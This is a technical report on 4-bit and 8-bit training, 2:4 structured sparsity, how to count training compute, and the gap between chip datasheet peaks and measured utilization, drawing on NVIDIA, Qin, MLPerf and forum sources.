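NVIDIA later used 4-bit training for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA used NVFP4 for most linear layers but kept the last 15% of the network, the attention projections and the embeddings in BF16. By the end of training, the gradient was exactly zero for 7% of the parameters, and NVIDIA believes NVFP4 rounding contributed to this.

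NVIDIA also tested whether higher precision would help late in the run. It switched a copy of the model to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens and trained it to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved but the benchmark scores didn't, so NVIDIA kept NVFP4 to the end.

The larger run in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA said this was, to its knowledge, the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training.

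For comparison, NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. It didn't train a BF16 version from the start. On average, the NVFP4 loss was less than 0.4% above that of the copies. The gap grew to 0.33% and 0.34% in the first two tests. In the third it fell to 0.03%, but training was becoming unstable in both formats by then, so that figure is not good evidence that the gap had disappeared.

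The run diverged twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure, at around 8 trillion tokens, to a change that accumulated the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Going back to FP32 fixed it. NVIDIA never found out why the second happened, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't prevent it, which suggests continued use of FP4 wasn't the cause. Starting to lower the learning rate earlier helped, and NVIDIA shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

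### From a loss gap to a discount

A gap of 1% sounds negligible, but closing it can take a lot of compute because most of the loss is the floor E. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69), a model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of

$$0.152 + 0.094 + 1.69 = 1.936$$

One percent of this loss is 0.019, or 8% of the 0.246 that more training could remove. That part shrinks slowly as compute grows, so removing 8% of it takes about 70% more operations if parameters and tokens grow in the same proportion. Closing a 1.5% gap takes about 120% more operations.

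The other comparisons in the table use the same method, counting only active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The rows for Kim and colleagues use the law from their own paper. Where a source gives only an upper limit for the gap, the table uses that limit, so the true penalty could be smaller.

| Comparison | Loss gap | Extra operations needed | Value per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 and BF16, 0.4–0.9 billion parameters (Kim and colleagues) | about 0.1% | 3% | 0.97 |
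| FP8 and BF16, 16 and 230 billion (DeepSeek) | under 0.25% | up to 8–11% | 0.9 or more |
| NVFP4 and BF16, 0.4–0.9 billion (Kim and colleagues) | 1.1% | 22–32% | 0.76–0.82 |
| NVFP4 and BF16, 30 billion (Agrusa and colleagues) | under 0.81% | up to 30% | 0.77 or more |
| NVFP4 and BF16, 8 billion (Agrusa and colleagues) | under 1.2% | up to 60% | 0.63 or more |
| NVFP4 and BF16 copies, 550 billion (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | 0.3–0.4% | 24–34% | 0.75–0.81 |
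| NVFP4 and FP8, 12 billion (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*) | 1.5% | 120% | 0.45 |

These are rough estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues used different data and ordinary dense models, and the result depends heavily on the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024 and got a higher floor, which would raise the 120% in the last row to about 170%. The values are also averages over whole recipes that include some BF16 layers, so an operation with FP4 inputs may be worth a little less.

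However, a developer can recover much of the loss by finishing in higher precision. NVIDIA found that switching its 12-billion-parameter model from NVFP4 to BF16 while the learning rate was falling reduced the gap. If a small amount of BF16 training at the end can recover most of the loss, the earlier FP4 operations must have contributed nearly as much to training as BF16 operations would have. In that case, the loss comes largely from running the model with rounded weights and activations. This may also partly explain why benchmark scores hold up so well, since NVIDIA ran the benchmarks for the 12-billion-parameter model in BF16. An FP4 operation could therefore be worth closer to 1 in a run that ends in BF16 than in one that stays in FP4.

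*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a training run that used NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens and then switched to BF16. NVFP4 made training only about 20% faster overall, even though the chips' peak rate is much higher in that format. At that speedup, a recipe that needed 30% more operations than BF16 to reach the same loss would take longer.

### Where evidence is missing

No published comparison settles the discount at the largest scales. In the largest start-to-finish comparison described here, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in two formats, using about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for each run, and neither run used BF16 as its main format. In the same paper, NVIDIA estimated that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, or at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

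It isn't clear whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale. The law by Kim and colleagues implies that a 4-bit run needs a larger percentage of extra compute as models improve. NVIDIA's measurements look more encouraging. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported a gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion, and the later gap for Ultra was under 0.4%. But the Ultra figure comes from short BF16 continuations of an NVFP4 run, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have been further ahead. A smaller percentage gap also doesn't always mean that less extra compute would close it, because the reducible part of the loss shrinks with scale.

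Evidence on reinforcement learning is even scarcer. In this stage, the model generates answers (rollouts), software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often generate rollouts at a different precision than they use for training. The two versions of the model then assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, so the training version learns from a slightly different mix of answers than it would have generated itself.

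LMSYS (2026) published a recipe that reduces this mismatch by using MXFP8 for both rollouts and training, with some arrays still in BF16. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* combined FP8 rollouts with NVFP4 training and corrected for the mismatch by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. Performance came within 2% of an all-BF16 run. Converting that 2% into extra operations would require a scaling law for reinforcement learning that includes precision, but the laws above were all fitted to pretraining loss.

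## How does structured sparsity double a throughput figure?

Low precision reduces the work in each multiplication, while sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, which don't change the sum. Zeros in random places save little time because a chip multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once. The 2:4 pattern puts zeros in predictable places, with at least two in every four consecutive values. NVIDIA introduced hardware for this pattern in the A100, and newer AMD chips have a similar feature.

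### A row of eight weights

*Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra et al., 2021) describes how NVIDIA's hardware handles the pattern. The table applies this method to eight weights in two groups of four.

| Position in group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| After pruning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
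| Activation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 1.8 | – | – | −0.7 | – | 2.4 | −0.8 | – |

1. Software prunes the row. It keeps the two weights with the largest magnitude in each group and sets the other two to zero.
2. It stores only the four remaining weights: 0.9, −0.7, 0.6 and −0.8.
3. It also stores a 2-bit index for each one, giving its position in the group: 0, 3, 1 and 2. With 16-bit weights, the row now takes 72 bits instead of 128. With 8-bit weights, it takes 40 instead of 64.
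4. The chip uses the indices to pick out the matching activations, which are 2, 1, 4 and 1.
5. It multiplies the four pairs and adds the products, which gives 2.7.

The original row would have given 3.0. The difference comes entirely from the pruning, since skipping the zeros afterwards is exact.

Suppose the chip can do four multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. The original row needs eight multiply-accumulates, or 16 operations, and takes two cycles. The pruned row needs four, or 8 operations, and takes one cycle. In both cases the chip performs 8 operations per cycle. But for its sparse figure, NVIDIA counts the pruned row as 16 operations, because the dense row would have needed that many, which gives 16 per cycle.

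This raises the A100's BF16 peak from 312 to 624 trillion operations per second. Additional zeros don't raise it further, because the compressed format always holds two values per group. If a group has three zeros, the chip stores one of them and multiplies by it. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse.

### How much faster sparse chips run

The doubled rate is achievable in a narrow test. *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, a 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports tests of the GB10, the chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computer. In NVFP4, the chip reached about 511 trillion operations per second dense and 1,014 to 1,022 trillion sparse, slightly above the advertised 500 and 1,000. Other owners ran the same program at normal clock speeds and got sparse rates of 973 to 1,008 trillion.

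The sparse instruction covers 128 positions along each row in the time the dense one covers 64. Half of the 128 hold zeros, so the chip still performs only about 510 trillion operations per second. The program also kept all its numbers in registers, next to the multipliers, but a real dense matrix multiplication on the same chip peaked at about 375 trillion because the memory couldn't deliver numbers fast enough.

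The "2:4" in the post's title is probably inexact, because Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, found that another Blackwell chip uses a different pattern for FP4. That pattern keeps two of the four adjacent pairs in each group of eight values. It also removes half the values and doubles the peak throughput, but it leaves fewer options for which values to keep.

Qin also timed the large matrix multiplications of an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding 2:4 sparsity to FP8 made them 1.42 times as fast on an H100, 1.65 times on an L40S and 1.33 times on a Blackwell workstation chip. On the workstation chip, sparse NVFP4 was 1.4 times as fast as dense NVFP4.

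The gain shrinks further in a complete model, because attention and other steps don't speed up. The next table shows Qin's results for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, using vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The sparse rows use Sparse-Llama, a version of the model that other developers pruned and retrained.

| Version | Reading prompts (thousand tokens per second) | Generating text, 64 requests at once (tokens per second) |
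|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 | 41.4 | 6,424 |
| 2:4 BF16 | 40.7 | 6,477 |
| Dense FP8 | 58.9 | 8,556 |
| 2:4 FP8 | 74.6 | 9,914 |

In FP8, sparsity made prompt reading 27% faster and generation 16% faster. In BF16 it made almost no difference. Qin attributes this to vLLM's sparse code, because sparsity sped up isolated multiplications by 44% on the same chip with NVIDIA's library.

The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second for both dense FP8 and sparse BF16, but the two peaks don't represent equally useful speed. In Qin's tests of isolated multiplications, sparse BF16 ran at only 74% of the speed of dense FP8, and its numerical error was at least five times as large.

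Measured speedups can exceed a factor of two when the dense multiplication used for comparison is slow. *SlideSparse* (Shao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that INT8 sparsity made multiplications more than six times as fast on a B200, and explains that NVIDIA's library for dense INT8 multiplication was poorly optimized for that chip.

### Accuracy after pruning

Early results suggested that 2:4 pruning barely affected accuracy. Mishra and colleagues trained each model, pruned it once, then repeated the full training with the zeros fixed in place. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.1% before and 76.2% after. BERT-Large scored 91.9 on a question-answering test both times. Some small image models lost one to four percentage points, but recovered them when the researchers reordered the columns of the weight matrices before pruning, so that large weights were less likely to share a group.

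Large language models have been harder to prune. Qin measured Llama-3.1-8B in FP8 on 250 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions:

| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55% |
| Pruned, not retrained | 17.82 | 3% |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens (Qin) | 8.25 | 31% |
| Retrained on 13 billion tokens (Sparse-Llama) | 8.19 | 63% |

The two retrained models have nearly the same perplexity, but one solves twice as many problems, so perplexity is a poor guide to whether retraining has finished. The GSM8K scores show that Sparse-Llama recovered the lost math ability, but their margin of error, about six points either way, is too wide to show that pruning improved it.

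Sparse-Llama's perplexity is still well above the dense model's. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and the gap in loss is about 14%. Converting the same model from BF16 to FP8 without pruning raised its loss by only about 0.4%.

Qin explains that using more bits reduces rounding errors but cannot restore a deleted weight. For values that follow a bell curve, 2:4 pruning introduces an error of 36% even if the remaining values stay in 16 bits, compared with 0.6% for rounding all the values to INT8. The pairwise pattern is even worse. After 1 billion tokens of retraining, Qin's pairwise NVFP4 model solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the dense NVFP4 model.

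Milder pruning preserves more accuracy. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with different sparsity patterns. The model's average score on reasoning tests fell from 54.0% to 15.3% with 2:4, but only to 51.6% with 6:8, which removes two weights in every eight. Their software runs 6:8 models on 2:4 hardware by splitting each group of eight into three overlapping groups of four, each with at most two nonzero weights. The 12 resulting positions take as long as 6 dense ones, so the speedup can be at most 8/6, or 1.33. The software reached this limit on an A100 when processing prompts in INT8.

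Another option is to leave part of each weight matrix dense. *SpenseGPT* (Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari, 2026) did this without retraining and generated text up to 1.2 times as fast on a B200 in FP8 while preserving accuracy.

### Sparsity during training

The standard recipe of training, pruning and retraining speeds up the finished model but makes training longer. Speeding up training itself requires sparse multiplications while the weights are still changing.

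Sparse weights alone can speed up training by at most 1.5 times, even with perfect hardware. Of the 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, 4 come from multiplications by weights, and the chip can skip half of those. The other 2 come from multiplying activations by error signals to compute how each weight should change. Sparse weights don't reduce this part because the multiplication doesn't use the weights, so the total falls only from 6 to 4. Mishra and colleagues add that the backward pass uses the transposed weight matrix, so the zeros have to fit the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns.

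Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, therefore made the activations in feed-forward layers sparse as well. These layers account for a large share of the arithmetic in big models. Their models used squared ReLU, which turns negative activations into zeros and squares the rest. During training, more than 90% of its outputs became zero. Since 2:4 hardware can skip only half the values, they used a format called V:N:M, which keeps four columns out of every M in a block and then applies 2:4 to those four. When M is 16, one value in eight remains.

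They first trained a 1-billion-parameter model with sparsity throughout:

| What was sparse | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.758 |
| Activations, 2:4 | 2.755 |
| Activations, V:N:M | 2.789 |
| One of the two feed-forward weight matrices, 2:4 | 2.784–2.785 |
| Both feed-forward weight matrices, 2:4 | 2.844 |

Activation sparsity in the 2:4 pattern did not raise the loss, presumably because most of the values it removed were already zero. Pruning both weight matrices raised the loss by 3.1%. By comparison, Agrusa and colleagues found a gap of under 1.2% when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4.

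To recover the loss, Madhyastha and colleagues used sparse steps early in training and dense steps later. The 1-billion-parameter model trained for 30,000 steps of each kind and finished with a loss of 2.755, slightly below the dense model's 2.758. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for 10,000 sparse steps and 38,000 dense ones, and finished at 1.866, slightly above the dense model's 1.863.

The reported speedups of 1.35 and 1.39 times come from timings of individual multiplications, not of the training runs. The figure for the larger model is hard to reconcile with its training recipe. Since 38,000 of its 48,000 steps were dense, the speedup would be only 1.26 times even if the sparse steps took no time, unless the dense model used for comparison trained for more steps.

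### Use by frontier developers

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trains or serves its models with 2:4 sparsity. Open-source support has also declined. vLLM removed its 2:4 code in March 2026, and the documentation for its companion tool for shrinking models, *What is LLM Compressor?*, cites a "lack of hardware support and user interest". Cerebras' *Introducing Sparse Llama* describes GPU sparsity as rarely used for language models, though Cerebras sells competing chips.

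This is weak evidence about what companies do internally, since they publish little about how they serve their models. But it supports having outsiders estimate a developer's training compute with the dense peak unless the developer reports using sparsity.

### Nominal and performed operations

The total for a sparse training run can count either nominal operations, which a dense model of the same size would need, or performed operations, which the chips carry out.

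In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting the operations actually performed. They would therefore count only nonzero parameters in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The recommendation is their own, not the Commission's.

Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model trains on 2 trillion tokens, and every matrix multiplication has one 2:4 sparse input, so the chips skip half the arithmetic.

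- The nominal total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The performed total is 6 × 35 billion × 2 trillion = 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

On 1,000 H100s, with BF16 numbers and 40% utilization, the run takes about 12.3 days, or 1.06 million seconds. Estimating from the hardware gives either total, depending on the peak:

$$1{,}000 \times 1.06 \times 10^{6} \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{23}$$

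$$1{,}000 \times 1.06 \times 10^{6} \times 1{,}979 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \approx 8.4 \times 10^{23}$$

The dense peak should therefore be used with performed operations, and the sparse peak with nominal ones. Utilization has to be calculated with the same pairing. If a developer divides nominal operations by the dense peak, this run's utilization is 80%. An outsider who then uses that 80% with the sparse peak gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the performed total.

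In their hardware method, Erben and colleagues tell readers to "substitute the according peak FLOP performance" for 2:4 sparsity, without saying which peak they mean. A reader could easily use the datasheet's sparse figure, which would give the nominal total and contradict their own rule. Their annex suggests adjusting utilization instead, which can give the right answer if the adjustment removes the skipped operations.

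The dense peak also works when only some multiplications are sparse. If only the weights in the example were sparse, each parameter would take 4 FLOP per token, and the run would perform 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total. At the same utilization, the run would take 16.4 days, and multiplying by the dense peak would again give the performed total. The sparse peak would give 1.12 × 10²⁴, which matches neither count. Counting only the nonzero parameters in the formula would give 4.2 × 10²³, which is too low because the chips still compute weight changes at full cost.

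These examples assume that sparsity doubles the speed. Qin measured a speedup of 1.42 times on an H100. At that speedup, a dense utilization of 40% would fall to about 28% of the dense peak, because the chip would perform fewer real operations per second.

A count of arithmetic should show the saving when a developer reaches the same result with fewer operations, whether through sparsity or a better training method. This holds even against the best argument for nominal counting, that a sparse model might be as capable as the dense model it replaces. Nominal counts also depend on how the software arranges the zeros. In the 6:8 method of Shao and colleagues, eight original weights need 16 operations when dense. The chip performs 12, but a count based on the sparse peak would be 24, because the software has spread the weights over 12 positions. The US export-control score avoids the problem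 by using dense rates.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the experts (sub-networks) for each token, and the chip gets no instruction to run the others for that token. The chosen experts run as ordinary dense multiplications, so the applicable peak is the datasheet's dense figure, which counts no skipped operations. An expert that isn't used for one token can process and learn from the next, whereas a pruned weight is zero for every token.

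Erben and colleagues count only active parameters in both cases. Nemotron 3 Ultra's total of 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is likewise based on its 55 billion active parameters. Counting all 550 billion would make the total ten times as large.

A model can combine both kinds of sparsity. If every multiplication in a run like Nemotron 3 Ultra's also had a 2:4 sparse input, the number of operations performed would halve again, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The V:N:M format of Madhyastha and colleagues combines both kinds in a single layer. Its router chooses columns for each token, much as a larger router chooses experts, and 2:4 sparsity then halves the remaining operations. When M is 16, the chip performs one-eighth of the dense layer's operations. Choosing columns reduces the count by a factor of four, and the chip's sparse peak includes only the remaining factor of two, from 2:4 sparsity.

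## How far do datasheet peaks lie above what AI workloads reach?

The largest number on a chip's datasheet usually combines the shortest number format with 2:4 sparsity. Training runs rarely use both, and they reach only part of the peak that applies to them. NVIDIA's GB200 rack has a headline peak of 1,440 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations), but training a large model on it in FP8 reaches about 150.

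### From headline to training speed

The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's product page lists its NVFP4 speed as "1,440 | 720 PFLOPS". The first figure is sparse and the second dense, according to the notes to NVIDIA's Blackwell datasheet of October 2025. The rows for longer formats have one figure each, 720 for FP8 and 360 for BF16, and both are sparse. So 720 is both the dense NVFP4 rate and the sparse FP8 rate.

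| Step | Rack (petaFLOP/s) | Per chip (petaFLOP/s) | Share of headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: NVFP4, sparse | 1,440 | 20 | 100% |
| Remove sparsity: NVFP4, dense | 720 | 10 | 50% |
| Convert to the format in use: FP8, dense | 360 | 5 | 25% |
| Apply measured utilization: 43% | 153 | 2.1 | 11% |

The utilization comes from NVIDIA's *Performance* tables for the June 2026 release of its training software, which list 2,129 trillion operations per second per chip for training Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, in FP8.

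The last step varies a lot between workloads. The next table adds other results from the same release and an independent BF16 measurement from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026). Rates are in trillions of operations per second per chip.

| Workload on GB200 | Dense peak | Measured | Utilization | Share of headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 | 10,000 | 2,944 | 29% | 15% |
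| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 5,000 | 2,129 | 43% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | 5,000 | 1,292 | 26% | 6% |
| Llama-type 8B model, BF16 (Hu) | 2,500 | 1,090 | 44% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, NVFP4 | 10,000 | 587 | 6% | 3% |

Halving the sparse figure doesn't always give the dense one. For the newer GB300 rack, NVIDIA lists FP4 at 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense, so halving the sparse figure gives 720, which is a third too low. Halving works for FP8 and BF16 on the same rack.

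### How NVIDIA defines Rubin's 4-bit rate

NVIDIA lists two NVFP4 rates per chip for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell: 50 petaFLOP/s for "inference" and 35 for "training". The footnotes mark the inference rate as sparse and the training rate as dense, a difference the labels don't show. Sparsity raises the rate by only 43% here.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that, at the January 2026 launch, NVIDIA promised five times the GB200's inference performance and 3.5 times its training performance. The inference ratio divides Rubin's sparse figure of 50 by the GB200's dense figure of 10. The ratio is 2.5 when both figures are sparse and 3.5 when both are dense.

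The safer figure for inference is also 35 until outsiders repeat NVIDIA's tests of Rubin's sparsity. NVIDIA could defend the factor of five by arguing that customers will use that sparsity. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that users can switch on an "adaptive" 2:4 format with a flag when running a model, and that most models can use it without retraining. NVIDIA also showed benchmark scores close to the dense ones. That would be a big change from weight pruning on older chips, which in Qin's tests removed nearly all of a model's math ability before retraining.

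### Other makers

AMD's datasheet for the MI300X lists dense and sparse rates on separate lines, which is easier to read than a footnote. The dense rate is 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the rate with structured sparsity is 2,615 trillion.

Google's TPUs have no 2:4 sparsity mode, so their quoted peaks are dense, but Google has changed the number format it quotes. It listed 918 trillion operations per second in BF16 for its Trillium chip and 4,614 trillion in FP8 for the next one, Ironwood (TPU7x). The quoted peak rose fivefold, while the BF16 peak rose about 2.5 times.

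Huawei's 2025 roadmap gave its Ascend 950 chips 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and 2 petaFLOP/s in FP4. That FP4 rate is a tenth of the GB200's headline figure of 20 petaFLOP/s, but a fifth of the GB200's dense FP4 rate of 10 petaFLOP/s.

### What low precision adds in practice

NVIDIA compared four training formats on B200 chips, using models with 8 billion parameters. Rates are again in trillions of operations per second per chip.

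| Format | Dense peak | Measured | Utilization | Speedup at peak | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,250 | 1,165 | 52% | 1 | 1 |
| FP8, one scale per array | 4,500 | 1,547 | 34% | 2 | 1.33 |
| MXFP8 | 4,500 | 1,540 | 34% | 2 | 1.32 |
| NVFP4 | 9,000 | 1,850 | 21% | 4 | 1.59 |

Part of the 1.59 gain comes from saved memory rather than faster arithmetic, because the shorter numbers freed enough memory for the NVFP4 run to process twice as many texts at once on each chip.

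Larger models usually gain more from FP8. In an earlier NVIDIA test on H100s, it gave training speedups of 1.30x for Llama 3 8B, 1.43x for 70B and 1.53x for 405B. On B200s, MXFP8 gave speedups of 1.28x to 1.37x.

Hu tested 4-bit training on GB200s with an 8-billion-parameter model, comparing NVIDIA's standard software with his own. He trained the model once with each, using 160 billion tokens per run.

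| Version | Speed relative to BF16 | Share of dense FP4 peak | Final training loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 software, last four layers in BF16 | 1.44 | 16% | 0.87% |
| NVIDIA's NVFP4 software, all layers | 1.47 | 16% | 1.34% |
| Hu's MXFP4 software, with Hadamard transforms | 1.98 | 22% | 2.11% |
| Hu's MXFP4 software, without them | 2.01 | 22% | 6.53% |

Better software can evidently recover a lot of speed, though Hu also used larger batches for his own versions than for BF16. The fastest version had by far the worst loss. The ranking of the other versions by loss is less certain, because Hu's version with Hadamard transforms did slightly better than BF16 on separate validation text.

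Hu gives the utilization of his fastest version as 88% rather than 22% because he divides by the BF16 peak. This compares the run's speed with the maximum possible for BF16 training, and he notes that the result can exceed 100%.

### Where the speed goes

**Operations that stay in BF16.** Only some of the arithmetic speeds up. If a fraction f of the operations moves to a format with r times the peak rate, the speedup can be at most

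$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/r}$$

Hu's formula gives 57.9 billion operations per token for his model with texts of 8,192 tokens. About 41.9 billion are in the linear layers of the model's 32 blocks, 12.9 billion in attention and 3.2 billion in the output layer. NVIDIA's NVFP4 test kept the last four blocks in BF16. In a model like Hu's, that would leave 63% of the operations in FP4 and limit the speedup to 1.9 times with r = 4. The FP8 test kept the first and last blocks in BF16, which would limit the speedup to 1.5 times with r = 2.

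The formula counts attention between every pair of tokens, but each token uses only the ones before it. Software that skips the unneeded half raises the limits to about 2.1 and 1.6. Unconverted operations alone therefore explain most of the difference between the peak ratio of 4 and the measured ratio of 1.59.

Attention can also run in FP4. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports a forward pass about twice as fast as BF16 on a GB200, reaching at most 2,998 trillion operations per second, or 30% of the chip's dense FP4 peak. But its results were noticeably less accurate than those of a version that used FP8 for part of the calculation.

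**Scaling and casting.** Before a chip can multiply in NVFP4, software has to find the largest value in the whole array, compute the scale factors, round the numbers and pack them. The chip handles the array in pieces, and it can't pack any of them until it has found the maximum of every piece. Training also needs each gradient in two layouts, one grouped by row and one by column. If a separate program does each step, the chip repeatedly writes 16-bit numbers to memory and reads them back. Hu gained speed by merging these steps. MXFP4 was fastest partly because each block of 32 values needs only its own maximum.

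Fine-grained scaling is slow on older hardware. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, explains that the H100 has no hardware support for applying separate scales to small blocks, so software has to apply them in the middle of the matrix multiplication. He cites an NVIDIA estimate that DeepSeek's FP8 recipe was only 38% faster than BF16.

**Memory bandwidth.** *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) measured FP8 training on a DGX Spark, whose memory is slow for its arithmetic speed. FP8 sped up training by 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 22% for 3 billion and 41% for 7 billion, but gave no speedup for 0.5 billion. In the small models, steps that mainly move data took up most of the time, and converting to FP8 added more data to move.

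**Communication.** A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, so each expert layer has to send tokens to other chips and collect the results. NVIDIA claimed a world record for training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s at 1,648 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 33% of the chip's dense FP8 peak.

When communication and other overheads take up most of the time, a faster format speeds up training very little. In the June tables, NVFP4 trained Nemotron 3 Super only 3% faster than MXFP8 on the GB200. In the April 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* tables, it was 11% slower on the B200, though the two runs divided the model among chips differently. NVIDIA also forced an even distribution of tokens among experts in the April tests. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, which may make it slower.

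Schultheis and Alistarh reached only 27–34% utilization when training models in FP8 on four L40S cards, a professional NVIDIA product, compared with 51–61% on four RTX 4090 gaming cards. The L40S cards never ran at their stated peak, apparently because heat or power limits slowed them down.

Software updates can change utilization on the same chip within months. On DeepSeek-V3, the GB200 rose from an earlier result of 606 to 1,292 with the June software. NVIDIA's record on the newer chip is only 1.28 times the June result, but NVIDIA compares it with the earlier one and presents the nearly threefold difference as the gain from one chip generation. Comparing formats across software releases is just as misleading. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B trained on the GB200 at 433 in BF16 in April and at 943 in MXFP8 in June, a ratio of 2.2. Since the peaks differ by a factor of only two, better software must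 account for part of the gain.

Isolated multiplications avoid most of these losses. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports about 96% of peak in BF16, FP8 and FP4. But the exact figures are doubtful, because the reported FP6 rate of 5,134 trillion operations per second exceeds the maximum of 4,500 to 5,000 that NVIDIA lists for its data-center Blackwell chips.

### MLPerf results

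MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a cluster takes to train a model to a set quality. Training time is a fairer test of low precision than operations per second because it includes any extra steps a format needs to reach the target. In round 5.1, NVIDIA's entries that used NVFP4 switched to FP8 for the last few iterations.

The results still don't isolate the effect of precision, since entrants choose their own formats, chips and software. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* highlights two results from round 6.0, published in June 2026. Microsoft Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200 chips, and CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), AMD describes an FP8 run of the image model FLUX.1 on 64 of its MI325X chips.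 None of these three results has a matching BF16 run.

The benchmark runs are also very short. Even at their full dense FP4 peak, Azure's chips could have performed only 3.5 × 10²² operations in the run's 7.07 minutes. Meta trained the original model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 1,000 times as many. MLPerf results therefore provide little evidence about the loss gaps and instabilities that appear late in long 4-bit runs.

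### The DGX Spark dispute

NVIDIA's product page for the DGX Spark advertises "Up to 1 petaFLOP FP4 AI Performance". In October 2025 the programmer John Carmack complained that his unit drew only 100 of its rated 240 watts and delivered about half the quoted performance. As PC Gamer quotes him, he assumed that one petaFLOP of sparse FP4 equals 125 teraFLOP (trillion operations) of dense BF16. As with the GB200, the figure halves to 500 teraFLOP without sparsity, again to 250 in FP8, and again to 125 in BF16.

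News reports mixed up these labels. Tom's Hardware gave 125 TFLOPS as the dense equivalent of the FP4 figure without mentioning that this is the BF16 rate. The dense FP4 rate is 500 TFLOPS. Law (2025) reported that Carmack's machine reached "about 480 TFLOPS in FP4, or roughly 60 TFLOPS in BF16". The 480 is probably the BF16 result multiplied by eight, not a separate FP4 test.

Schultheis and Alistarh did somewhat better on the same type of machine. Their speeds for the 7-billion-parameter model work out to roughly 73 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 103 trillion in FP8. They too suspected that power limits kept the machine below its advertised performance.

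The most detailed complaint is *NVFP4 on DGX Spark / GB10 is broken*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum by a customer who had spent about $38,000 on nine units. The customer wanted NVIDIA to publish the dense FP4 peak as prominently as the sparse one, and to fix its software. In one of the cited tests, a model generated 44.6 tokens per second in FP8 but only 39.5 in NVFP4. When NVIDIA later reused the petaFLOP claim for its RTX Spark, a user mocked the claim in another thread, *Shameless*.

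Other forum users defended NVIDIA. One replied that the official specifications had always described the petaFLOP figure as sparse, that the memory bandwidth was public, and that NVFP4 now worked, largely thanks to code from NVIDIA employees. The tests in *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)* reached the advertised peaks, but only with an instruction that packs two 4-bit numbers into each byte. A more general instruction, which many programmers start with, gives each number a whole byte and runs at half the speed.

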